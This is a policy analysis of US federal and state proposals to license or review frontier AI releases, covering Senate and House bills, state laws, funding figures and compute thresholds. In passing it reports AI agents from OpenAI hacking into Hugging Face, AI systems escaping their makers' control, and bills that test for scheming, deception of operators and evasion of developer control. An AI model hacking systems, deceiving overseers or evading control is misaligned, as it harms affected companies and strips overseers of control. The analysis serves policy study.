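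The sponsors almost certainly intended a wait before deployment. They described the 90 days as a window for reviewing the model's safeguards, which would make little sense if the model were already deployed. The bill also lets the secretary of commerce set timelines by regulation for the duties in its notice section, so the secretary could create a waiting period in practice by requiring notice at least 90 days before release. But the secretary "may" do this and doesn't have to, whereas Congress wrote the waiting period for mergers into the statute.

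How much the omission matters depends on the kind of release. If the company offers its model through a website, a later prohibition could still work, because "deploy" includes providing access and the company could shut the service down. If it publishes the model's parameters, people will have downloaded them long before the office finishes its review. Officials most need time to decide before an open release, and the bill does not guarantee it.

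The April framework's tiers of license offered another way to deal with open models, but S. 5616 omits them. The bill defines deployment as any release, sale or access outside the developer's custody, and treats a trial with one outside laboratory much like public release. The office can prohibit deployment, but it has no express power to limit it to vetted customers, or to allow a public chatbot while forbidding publication of the model's parameters.

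An official might tell a company that a narrower release would pass, and the company could ask for a re-review on that basis. The office must explain a prohibition and can add technical feedback, so the bill leaves some room for bargaining. But the restriction would be informal, and the bill does not say what would happen if the company later widened access. By dropping the tiers, the senators therefore gave up a formal way to limit a release, even if they had good reasons to drop the license. They could have kept the tiers by letting the office attach conditions to a release, as the government's foreign-investment committee does with purchases.

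### Fifteen days in the Senate

Groups that worry about catastrophic risk welcomed the bill. In the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks*, the group's director, Jason Green-Lowe, called it the first federal bill to provide for "robust oversight of frontier AI systems". His description seems fair, since the 2023 Blumenthal–Hawley framework was not a bill.

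MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, another advocacy group, wrote in *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks* that the bill would guard against both misuse and misalignment, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend. This is too generous, given the limit on what the office could test for. FedScoop, by contrast, presented the bill as a way to help frontier developers. The bill does offer them technical assistance and best practices, but it also includes prison terms, which a reader might not guess from that description.

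Despite its presumption of approval, the bill did not advance beyond referral to the Senate Commerce Committee. The American Institute of Physics' bill tracker page, *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act*, lists its introduction as the only action. The 118th Congress ended on January 3, 2025, fifteen days after the senators introduced the bill, and all unfinished bills lapsed. AGORA's entry, *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, lists it as defunct.

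The bill's failure is very weak evidence of whether Congress would have accepted review in place of a license, because no bill of this kind passes in two weeks around Christmas. The sponsors must have known that, and they probably wanted a finished text on the record before Romney left the Senate.

### Hawley and Blumenthal also drop the license

Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had put licensing first in their September 2023 framework. On September 29, 2025, they introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), which would require developers to take part in an Energy Department testing program but would not require a license. Both bipartisan Senate groups that had proposed licensing left it out of the bills they later wrote.

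The bill covers any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations, whatever its purpose, so it would cover even a weather model that large. By then, outside estimates put a few models above that threshold, including Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI. The energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a resolution approving it.

The same company must participate in the program and, when the secretary asks, hand over the materials needed to test its finished model. These can include code, training data and the model's parameters. Under the bill, no person may deploy a covered system "unless that person is in compliance" with these duties. The penalty for a violation is at least $1 million a day, whereas S. 5616 had set that sum as the maximum.

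This bill is closer to a license than S. 5616 in one respect, because a company that refuses to cooperate may not release its model, even if the government has found nothing wrong with it. Once the company cooperates, the department tests the model and gives the company a formal report on its risks. But the bill sets no standard the model must meet and gives the secretary no power to block a model that does badly, so the company could lawfully release it the day after receiving an alarming report.

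A company might not even have to wait for the report. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* described the bill as forcing developers to submit models for testing before release. That is the natural purpose of the deployment ban, but the text requires developers only to participate in the program and provide information. It does not define participation or set a deadline for the tests. A company that had joined the program could argue that it was free to deploy if the department had asked for nothing, while a company facing repeated requests might never be sure that it had complied.

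That uncertainty supports part of the criticism in *Review* (2025), a commentary on the bill by Chemical Facility Security News, a blog that follows security regulation. *Review* noted that the bill gives the department no regulatory oversight as such, but argued that mandatory disclosure backed by penalties amounts to "a de facto regulatory scheme" that was certain to grow into active regulation. It also pointed out that the bill provides no new money. The prediction of active regulation is too confident, since the program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. But the senators plainly had permanent oversight in mind, since the bill would require the energy secretary to send Congress a plan for it within 360 days, with recommendations on standards, certification and "licensing requirements".

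The bill therefore leaves licensing for the department to study. Hawley and Blumenthal argue for this order because Congress should base regulation on test results, which it did not yet have. The roadmap had also asked for more knowledge before rules, but it left testing voluntary for companies. Under S. 2938, the government would at least get the evidence, even from unwilling companies.

Besides weapons risks, the Energy Department would look for evidence of loss of control, "scheming behavior" in which a system deceives its operators, threats to critical infrastructure, and serious damage to civil liberties, competition and jobs. These include the danger that MIRI had said was missing from the April framework.

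Some of the definitions are very broad. One part of the definition of a loss-of-control scenario covers a system that behaves "contrary to its instruction," which would include many ordinary chatbot failures. This does little harm in a research program, because officials can sort the trivial cases from the serious ones, but it would be a poor test for refusing a license.

Under S. 2938, companies would also have to trust the government with their most valuable property, the code and parameters of their models. S. 5616 had required procedures to protect proprietary information. S. 2938 calls for classified testing but has no comparable rule to protect this material. If the department held several companies' models, it would be an attractive target for the foreign governments the senators were worried about.

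As of June 2026, LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* still listed the bill's referral to the Commerce Committee, on the day it was introduced, as the latest action. That summer, AI agents from OpenAI hacked into another technology company, Hugging Face. Several current and former employees of AI companies also went public with warnings before the two senators tried again in September. They wrote to congressional leaders to ask for a vote, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they argued.

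Two weeks later, Hawley was promoting a different bill, which would make companies liable for harm caused by AI agents they had recklessly designed. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, he objected to letting AI companies help write their own rules. IBM had also preferred liability to licensing in 2024, though Hawley wanted criminal penalties as well.

### The federal bills of 2026

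By the summer of 2026, senior politicians in both parties were discussing government power over the release of AI models more seriously than at any time since Altman's testimony. Even so, none of the leading bills would have required developers to get a license.

In June, the Trump administration set up a voluntary arrangement by executive order for companies to give the government frontier models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before release. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and the vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, proposed to make early access compulsory in S. 5061, the Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act. Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026) described the proposal as mandatory government testing of the most advanced models.

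The law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) calls the bill's review process "a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime." According to the paper, developers would have to give the National Security Agency access at least 21 days before release, but the release would not depend on the agency finishing its tests. Developers could also ignore any guidance the agency offered.

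Warner's bill would also require developers to join a public registry before release and set fines of at least $100,000 a day for denying the agency access. It defines frontier models by what they can do, as the roadmap favored, so a small biology model could be covered if it was dangerous enough. The bill leaves the technical tests to a board based at NIST. However, a developer might not know whether the law applied to its model until it had tested it.

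In the House, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) in July. Its licenses are for inspectors rather than developers. An under secretary of commerce would license independent organizations to assess the largest developers, and would have to revoke the license of any organization that lost its independence from the AI industry. An inspector could also lose its license if models it had verified turned out to be too risky, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to act on its advice. This would give inspectors a reason not to be lenient with the companies they assess.

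The bill uses the 10^26 compute threshold and adds tests of company size. Independent assessment applies only to developers that have earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI over the previous three years. Lighter duties, including a public safety plan and an annual audit, begin at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending. A well-funded laboratory that had a dangerous model but had not yet sold anything would be exempt from both sets of duties. The under secretary could raise these thresholds but not lower them, although MIRI had expected the compute threshold would need to come down.

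Under the *FRONTIER Act*, whether a model is acceptable depends on how its expected benefits compare with its catastrophic risks. Marcus had asked for much the same comparison in May 2023, but he wanted the burden to fall on the developer before release. Under the act, the government could stop a developer through an emergency order from the commerce secretary, who could suspend or restrict work on a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

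This power is narrower than a license because the government must first find an emergency, but broader because it covers a model's development and its use inside the company. The April license would have applied only when a company wanted to release something. The bill's list of catastrophic risks includes a model evading its developer's control, so officials could step in on the kind of danger MIRI had described, provided they knew about it in time. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that a company that defied an order could face civil or criminal penalties.

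Another House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down. The homeland security secretary could order a shutdown when a system caused certain catastrophic incidents. This power would address harm already under way, and it would not help with a model whose parameters are public.

The Senate's most important talks were private. In September, Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were negotiating a bill that might let the government block the release of unsafe models, according to Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. Companies could challenge a block in federal court, and they would have a "duty of care" to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. States could no longer enforce some of their own rules on the same risks.

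In May 2025, Cruz invited Altman to condemn prior approval. Sixteen months later, he was discussing a federal power to block releases. The two positions are compatible if the government has to justify each block and developers can otherwise release without asking permission. The senators behind the April 2024 framework drew the same distinction when they replaced their licensing proposal with S. 5616.

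The talks stalled by the end of the month. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it was unclear whether the negotiators could even introduce a bill before the November election. In October, Anthropic circulated a draft that would let the government block dangerous releases and require independent evaluation. This was a considerable step for a company that in 2023 had offered its voluntary policy as a prototype for regulation. But the draft would also override certain state laws. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the *FRONTIER Act*.

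Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas wanted to go well beyond licensing. They introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence and to pause advanced AI development, with no way for developers to apply for permission, until a federal agency exists to protect the public.

Representative Ro Khanna of California was planning the proposal that may come closest to a license. Crowell & Moring wrote in November that it would prohibit models capable of improving themselves until federal safeguards were in place, and would punish company employees who deployed "unauthorized systems". This presumably means that someone would have to authorize systems, but Khanna had yet to introduce the bill, so the standard for approval and who would apply it remained unknown.

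All of these bills faced opposition from the president, who called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", and from House Speaker Mike Johnson, who did not want to act before the election. Democrats then won majorities in both chambers, and Senate Democrats reelected Schumer as their leader on December 1. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) wrote in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it was still unclear what form Congress's work on AI would take. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* reported that Cruz hoped the two parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress. Unless the outgoing Congress passes these bills before it ends on January 3, 2027, their sponsors, including Hawley and Blumenthal, will have to introduce them again.

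## What became of the roadmap's requests

Congress never passed the emergency AI funding that Schumer, Rounds, Heinrich and Young asked for in May 2024. Non-defense spending on AI research in the following fiscal year came to about a tenth of their $32 billion target.

### The money

Congress funds agencies rather than voting on a single amount for AI, and the agencies later work out how much of their research counts as AI. The latest compilation of their figures, the National Science and Technology Council's *FY26 NITRD Budget Supplement* (2026), covers both military and civilian research. The roadmap's target was for non-defense work, so the last two columns below leave out the Pentagon and its research agency, DARPA.

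| Fiscal year | All federal AI research | Without the Pentagon | Share of $32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, actual | $3.91 billion | $3.11 billion | 10% |
| 2025, estimated from enacted appropriations | $4.19 billion | $3.34 billion | 10% |
| 2026, president's request | $2.82 billion | $2.19 billion | 7% |

Non-defense AI spending grew by about $230 million in the first fiscal year after the roadmap, but reaching the target would have taken an increase of almost $29 billion. In March 2025, Congress gave up on writing new spending bills for that year and extended most of the previous year's amounts, which left little room for new programs. Agencies received about $105 million in supplemental money for their core AI programs in fiscal 2025, but $100 million of it went to the Pentagon.

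The 2026 figure is President Trump's request. The council warns that final spending may differ, and it was probably higher. Trump wanted to cut the National Science Foundation's budget by more than half, to $3.9 billion, according to Axios' *Trump budget proposes big cuts to tech and science agencies* (2025), but Congress gave the foundation about $8.75 billion. The White House said the foundation's AI funding should stay at current levels, but the council's tables show its AI research falling from $890 million to $517 million under the request. If Congress kept AI's share of the foundation's larger budget roughly constant, total non-defense AI spending for 2026 would again be around a tenth of the target.

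These totals are approximate because agencies decide what to label as AI. NITRD, the federal program that coordinates computing research, calls its earlier AI figures "nondefense" but includes DARPA and other Pentagon offices in them. Federal Budget IQ put DARPA's share of the core AI request for fiscal 2025 at $314 million and the rest of the Pentagon's share at $233 million. CSIS's estimate of roughly $3.3 billion for that year may therefore include some military research. Such differences in labeling are far too small to make up the $29 billion gap.

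The $32 billion target was also equal to a sixth of all federal research and development spending, including the military's, which the Congressional Research Service estimated at $192.2 billion in fiscal 2025.

Even the full $32 billion would have been small beside private spending. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together spent roughly $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, about 120 times what the government spent on non-defense AI research, and planned to spend far more in 2026. The $32 billion would have been 8% of the companies' 2025 total. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the companies were mostly buying chips and data centers, and not all of that was for AI. Still, the gap weakens the argument that federal money would decide whether the United States stayed ahead of China. It doesn't weaken the case for funding work that companies have little reason to pay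 for, such as independent testing and computing power for universities.

One agency on the roadmap's list, the Bureau of Industry and Security, did attract more money. Trump asked for an extra $122 million for the bureau, which had a budget of about $191 million in fiscal 2024. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, a summary of a draft bill, lists $414.2 million for the bureau, but Congress has not enacted that amount. The roadmap may have helped a little, but both parties already wanted tighter controls on chip sales to China, and Trump had no reason to base his budget request on a document by Schumer.

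The administration also made AI a priority within a shrinking research budget. In April 2026 it proposed spending $1.2 billion on AI supercomputers while cutting non-defense research by 10% (Buntz (2026), in *The White House just proposed $1.5 trillion for Defense funding*). In July it pledged $5 billion for AI in government-backed science, the same day its senior science adviser told Congress that overall research funding would fall in 2027 (Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). The working group had wanted new money on top of existing research, so these plans would only partly meet its request even if Congress funded them.

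### The bills it named

The roadmap asked Congress to pass the CREATE AI Act, which would make the National AI Research Resource permanent. It cited two other bills, the Future of AI Innovation Act and the AI Grand Challenges Act, as examples of the prize programs it wanted to fund. All three were in progress before the roadmap came out, and none appears to have become law by December 2026.

The CREATE AI Act came closest to becoming law. Axios (2024) reported that the House Science Committee approved it in September 2024 as one of nine AI bills, and FedScoop reported that Heinrich also got it through the Senate Commerce Committee. The bill expired when that Congress ended. House sponsors reintroduced it in March 2025, and Young, Heinrich, Rounds and Cory Booker reintroduced it in the Senate as *S. 4441* (U.S. Congress, 2026). The House Science Committee approved it again on June 25, 2026,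 by a vote of 29–0, which LegiScan's *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025) lists as the bill's latest action.

A unanimous vote suggests that the obstacle is a lack of urgency more than opposition. MeriTalk noted that the resource already exists as a pilot, which the National Science Foundation started in January 2024 under Biden's executive order. The pilot began four months before the roadmap appeared and kept running after Trump revoked the order. Researchers therefore have some of what the roadmap wanted for them, but no guarantee that it will last.

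The Future of AI Innovation Act matters more for testing because it would give the government's AI testing center a basis in law. A 2024 version passed the Senate Commerce Committee by voice vote, according to MeriTalk. Sen. Todd Young, Maria Cantwell of Washington and two colleagues reintroduced it on February 26, 2026. *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026), from Young's office, describes its aims as voluntary standards and testbeds run with the national laboratories. Even if the bill became law, a developer could still release a model without testing it.

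The AI Grand Challenges Act would have the National Science Foundation run competitions with prizes of at least $1 million. Axios (2024) reported in April 2024 that Booker was preparing the bill with Rounds and Heinrich, so two of the roadmap's four authors were recommending their own bill. They reintroduced it in February 2026, and AIP's *AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026* (2026) lists no later action.

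Schumer had expected election bills to go first, but the three that the Rules Committee approved on the day he released the roadmap never became law. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, is a closer match to what the roadmap requested. It makes publishing intimate images of people without their consent a federal crime, including images made with AI. The roadmap had encouraged committees to legislate on AI-generated sexual material, and Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar introduced the bill a month after its release. Neither belonged to the working group, and other members of Congress were already writing deepfake bills before the roadmap, so the roadmap deserves at most some of the credit for the law.

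### The evaluation framework nobody wrote

The roadmap's request that mattered most for licensing was for an analytical framework specifying when the law should require evaluation before release. No Senate committee appears to have published one in the two and a half years since.

Individual senators proposed answers in S. 5616 and the 2025 Hawley–Blumenthal bill, but they were already working on the question before the roadmap, and neither bill got out of committee. The private talks between John Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar in September 2026 were closer to what the working group had in mind, since Cruz chaired the Commerce Committee. But the talks began after a summer of alarming incidents, which explain the timing better than a two-year-old request does.

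After Republicans won the Senate in November 2024, Schumer lost control of the floor schedule, and committee chairs had less reason to follow his group's advice.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The U.S. AI Safety Institute was also on the roadmap's funding list. In August 2024 it signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their models before release. The agreements came three months after the roadmap but carried out a plan the Biden administration had begun in 2023.

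In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The new name reflected the administration's turn from AI safety toward rapid growth, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026). The center became industry's main point of contact for testing and joint research. It kept evaluating models but gained no new authority over their release.

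Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the center in fiscal 2026. That is about 0.03 percent of $32 billion, and is enough to hire only a few specialists at the salaries AI companies pay.

In June 2026, the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill that would establish the center in law and authorize $20 million a year through fiscal 2032. Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called that amount insufficient and offered one amendment to raise it to $100 million and another to remove a limit on how many technical experts the center could hire. He withdrew both, saying that nobody yet knew the right numbers. The chairman, Brian Babin of Texas, also favored more money but worried about endangering the bill.

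By October the center had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because Trump had decided that the government should call AI "super intelligence". The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reports that the administration hired a director in April and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. The article also reports that the center has stopped publishing its research and that its budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

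Control of the center is also moving. On October 12, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported a plan to transfer three senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Critics told the Associated Press that political staff could alter or suppress the center's findings, while others thought being closer to the president might bring it more attention and money. Both could happen, but the critics' worry is harder to dismiss while the center publishes nothing, because outsiders cannot compare its findings with what the White House says about a model.

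The strongest defense of the roadmap, that it sensibly put testing capacity before rules, holds only if that capacity is built. By late 2026 the government had no rule requiring evaluations and no office that could carry out many of them, although the center had a role in the administration's voluntary scheme for testing frontier models before release.

### What the states required

State legislatures wrote the first binding American rules for frontier developers. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect on January 1, 2026. It uses the same threshold as the April framework, 10^26 operations, and counts later fine-tuning toward it. Most of its duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

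Suppose the company with 100,000 chips is above that revenue line. Under SB 53 it must publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks and protects the model's parameters from theft. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally, which is part of what MIRI had found missing from the April framework. When it finishes the new model on day 34, it must publish a summary of its risk assessment and disclose whether outside evaluators took part.

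The company can publish that report on the day of release. No official has to read it first, and an unfavorable assessment does not make the release unlawful. The company must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it creates an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own published framework. SB 53 has some force because it makes that framework enforceable, although the company decides what the framework promises.

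New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has similar rules on safety plans and a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services and requires large developers to register with it. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a large developer to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the removal of that clause from the final act. The clause would not have required a license, because the developer would have judged the risk itself and been held accountable afterward.

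SB 315 in Illinois adds annual independent audits, which partly provide the outside checks MIRI had wanted. But an annual audit need not coincide with a release. A company might launch a model in March and learn from its auditor in December that the safeguards had been weak. By then, millions of people could have used it. California's auditor registry lists the people who check AI systems but gives the state no say over when a developer releases a model.

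None of these measures requires a developer to get the state's permission before release. The states chose reporting, registration and audits instead. These go further than the voluntary testing the roadmap requested from companies, but not as far as the notice and review in S. 5616.

The roadmap did little to bring this about. If it influenced such state laws, it did so mainly by leaving states room to legislate. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, gave the usual explanation at a Washington panel on December 1, that states stepped in because Congress had not acted. His own bill, which he withdrew this year but plans to reintroduce, would require published safety protocols and incident reports.

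### Attempts to override the states

The first serious federal attempt to stop states from regulating AI came before SB 53 became law. House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into the 2025 budget bill. The Senate removed it on July 1 by a vote of 99 to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

Trump then tried to reach a similar result without Congress. Executive Order 14365, which he signed on December 11, 2025, created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that federal rules implicitly override conflicting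 state laws such as Colorado's AI Act.

None of these actions repeals a state law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, has argued that neither the president nor the commission can repeal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The group seems right that an executive order cannot erase a statute, though the Justice Department could still persuade a court that a particular law is unconstitutional. Pressure may also lead a state to change its law without a ruling. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law in May 2026, while lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department were pending.

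In Congress, a June 2026 draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan combined federal safety rules with a three-year override of many state AI laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The *FRONTIER Act*, which they introduced in July, would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. The California, New York and Illinois laws cover almost exactly these subjects. State rules for people who use AI, and protections for children, would remain in force.

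Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, argued on the December panel that differing state rules are especially hard on small businesses. That is a weak argument against the frontier laws, whose main duties apply only to very large developers. His association also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is tax revenue from faster AI adoption, which the association assumes rather than demonstrates. Fiefia objected to the three-year override because "three years is a lifetime in AI."

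On November 19, after Democrats had won both chambers, Trahan proposed changing the deal to "floor preemption", under which any state law more protective than the federal one would stand. Lau and colleagues reported that Obernolte had not agreed to the change and that Trahan might go ahead without him. Three days later the National Governors Association took a bipartisan position that would leave national and international risks to the federal government and let states govern how people use AI in areas the states already oversee (PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*). That division would presumably make catastrophic risks from frontier models a federal responsibility, so the governors may be more willing than their legislatures to give up laws like SB 53, provided Congress replaces them.

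### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to keep internal controls on their AI work, hire an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible for oversight. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

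The accord is the closest the government has come since May 2024 to the voluntary testing and restraint that the roadmap asked of companies. It is more specific than the roadmap about who inside and outside the company should monitor it. But Trump sought the accord after reports that AI systems had escaped their makers' control, and nothing suggests that he or the companies were following the Senate's advice.

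It also has the same weakness as the roadmap's request. The Associated Press found that the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance. Companies choose their auditors, can limit what the auditors see and can stop using them. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked what role remains for government testing if the largest companies build their own evaluation systems and hire outside evaluators.

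Trump gave the follow-up work to a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) notes that the force has no statutory authority, so it can advise and coordinate but cannot order a company to do anything. Trahan complained that it lacked a lasting strategy authorized by Congress. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* says the force has 120 days to report on AI risks, standards for advanced models and the consequences of too much regulation, with the report expected in early 2027. One question in its reported charter is whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass their safeguards. Such a reporting duty would resemble the one in Biden's revoked 2023 order.

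## Where the proposals part

The table below compares the two 2024 Senate documents with two later bills. S. 5616 came from the senators behind the April framework. S. 2938 is the Energy Department testing bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025.

| | April framework | Roadmap | S. 5616 | S. 2938 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of general-purpose or weapons-relevant models above 10^26 operations | Nobody by law; advice to all AI companies | Much the same models, including fine-tuned versions | Developers of any AI system above 10^26 operations |
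| What triggers the duty | Training (notice) and release (license) | Nothing binding | Training (standards) and release (test and notice) | Building, owning or substantially modifying a covered system |
| Who tests | Not settled | The company | The company, with a government test | The Energy Department, with outside assessors where feasible |
| Who decides on release | The oversight entity | The company | The company, unless Commerce prohibits it | The company, if it takes part in the program |
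| If officials do nothing | No release | Release | Release | Release, probably |
| Penalty | None stated | None | Up to $1 million a day; up to ten years in prison for defying a prohibition | At least $1 million a day |
| Fate | Rewritten as S. 5616, without the license | No emergency funding, no evaluation framework | Lapsed January 3, 2025 | Still in committee in June 2026 |

The April framework is the only one of the four proposals under which a slow or understaffed office would keep a model off the market. Whether that delay would be justified depends on several other disagreements, starting with how to choose which models to cover.

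### Compute or capability

The April framework and both bills set a threshold of 10^26 operations of training compute, while the roadmap encourages committees to look at what a system can do.

Very few models exceeded the compute threshold of 10^26 operations at first. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the inputs to AI, listed 33 publicly known models trained with at least 10^25 operations as of about mid-2025, and put only two above 10^26. These were xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26. Epoch called the Claude figure speculative and thought the true number was probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26, so that model may have been below the threshold. Epoch later estimated Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26, the largest training run it knew of.

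Then the link between compute and ability weakened. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each earlier generation of OpenAI's GPT models had used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before, and GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations to continue that pattern. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-5 was still better than GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks, including coding and search.

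The explanation is in how developers divide compute between two stages of training. Pre-training, when a model learns from a huge body of text, used to take about 100 times as much compute as post-training, the later stage that shapes how the model answers. Around September 2024, researchers learned to use post-training to teach models to reason through problems. Epoch gives the example of a model that costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, a developer could match that model's performance by spending the same $2 million on post-training and only $20 million on pre-training.

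At that rough ratio, a developer could use about 5 × 10^25 operations to match an older model trained with 5 × 10^26, and would need no license under the April framework. This is probably the best evidence against using compute alone. Epoch expected the effect to be temporary because post-training was growing so fast that it would soon account for much of the total compute. It also predicted that OpenAI's next flagship would use more compute than GPT-4.5. No public compute estimates appear to exist for the leading closed models of 2026, so outsiders can't check these predictions.

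Developers can stay below a training threshold in other ways. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites four that Pistillo and Villalobos identified: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding an existing model, and spending more compute on inference, meaning running the model after training. The last needs no new training. Suppose a model finds a working answer to a hard question on 5% of attempts. A user who runs it 20 times, and can recognize a right answer, has about a 64% chance of getting one. According to *Beyond Training*, none of the existing threshold rules it compared imposes any duty tied to inference.

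S. 2938 comes close to counting computing power used for more than training, perhaps by accident. Hawley and Blumenthal defined "computing power" to include the resources used to "train, validate, deploy, and run" AI models. But the threshold covers a system "trained using" that power, so a court would probably still count only the power used in training.

Even training compute is hard to define. A company might use a large model to write training material for a smaller one, and Epoch AI asks whether the larger model's compute should then count toward the smaller one's total. It is similarly unclear whether compute used for experiments should count. Epoch's estimates for particular models include only the final training run, although it reports that most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went to experiments. The April framework and the two bills leave both questions open.

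The outside estimates are also rough. When developers disclose little, Epoch estimates a model's training compute from its test scores. When it tried this on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It put GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, below the threshold, but later guessed that the model had cost only slightly less to train than Grok 4, which would suggest several times 10^26. This uncertainty would matter less under a license, because a developer knows how many chips it ran and for how long, and officials could have checked its figure against the hardware reports in the April framework.

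That is the main reason regulators keep using compute. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a useful threshold as a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what officials can measure. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Senate figure. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that leading developers Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind instead tie stricter controls in their own safety policies to what a model can do. But a company can test all its own models, while a regulator first has to know which companies to ask about theirs.

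Another problem with a fixed threshold is that more and more models pass it. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030 (61 in its conservative scenario, 528 in its aggressive one). These counts leave out separately fine-tuned versions, which S. 5616 would have covered.

Under the middle projection, about 205 new models would cross the threshold over three years, or 68 a year. If S. 5616's office reviewed each one for the full 90 days, it would have about 17 reviews open at a time, with about three specialists per review if it hired all 50 it could take on outside the civil-service rules. That office could choose to review only the worrying models, while a licensing office would have to decide on every one.

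*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) defends compute thresholds on the grounds that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. This is compatible with Epoch's projection because the frontier moves. In Epoch's middle scenario, only 11 models in 2030 would have more than a tenth of the compute of that year's largest run. Officials could therefore keep the number of cases small by raising the threshold every year or two. But if developers keep finding ways to do more with less compute, the danger is a reason to lower it, as MIRI told the senators in 2024, and officials can't do both with a single threshold.

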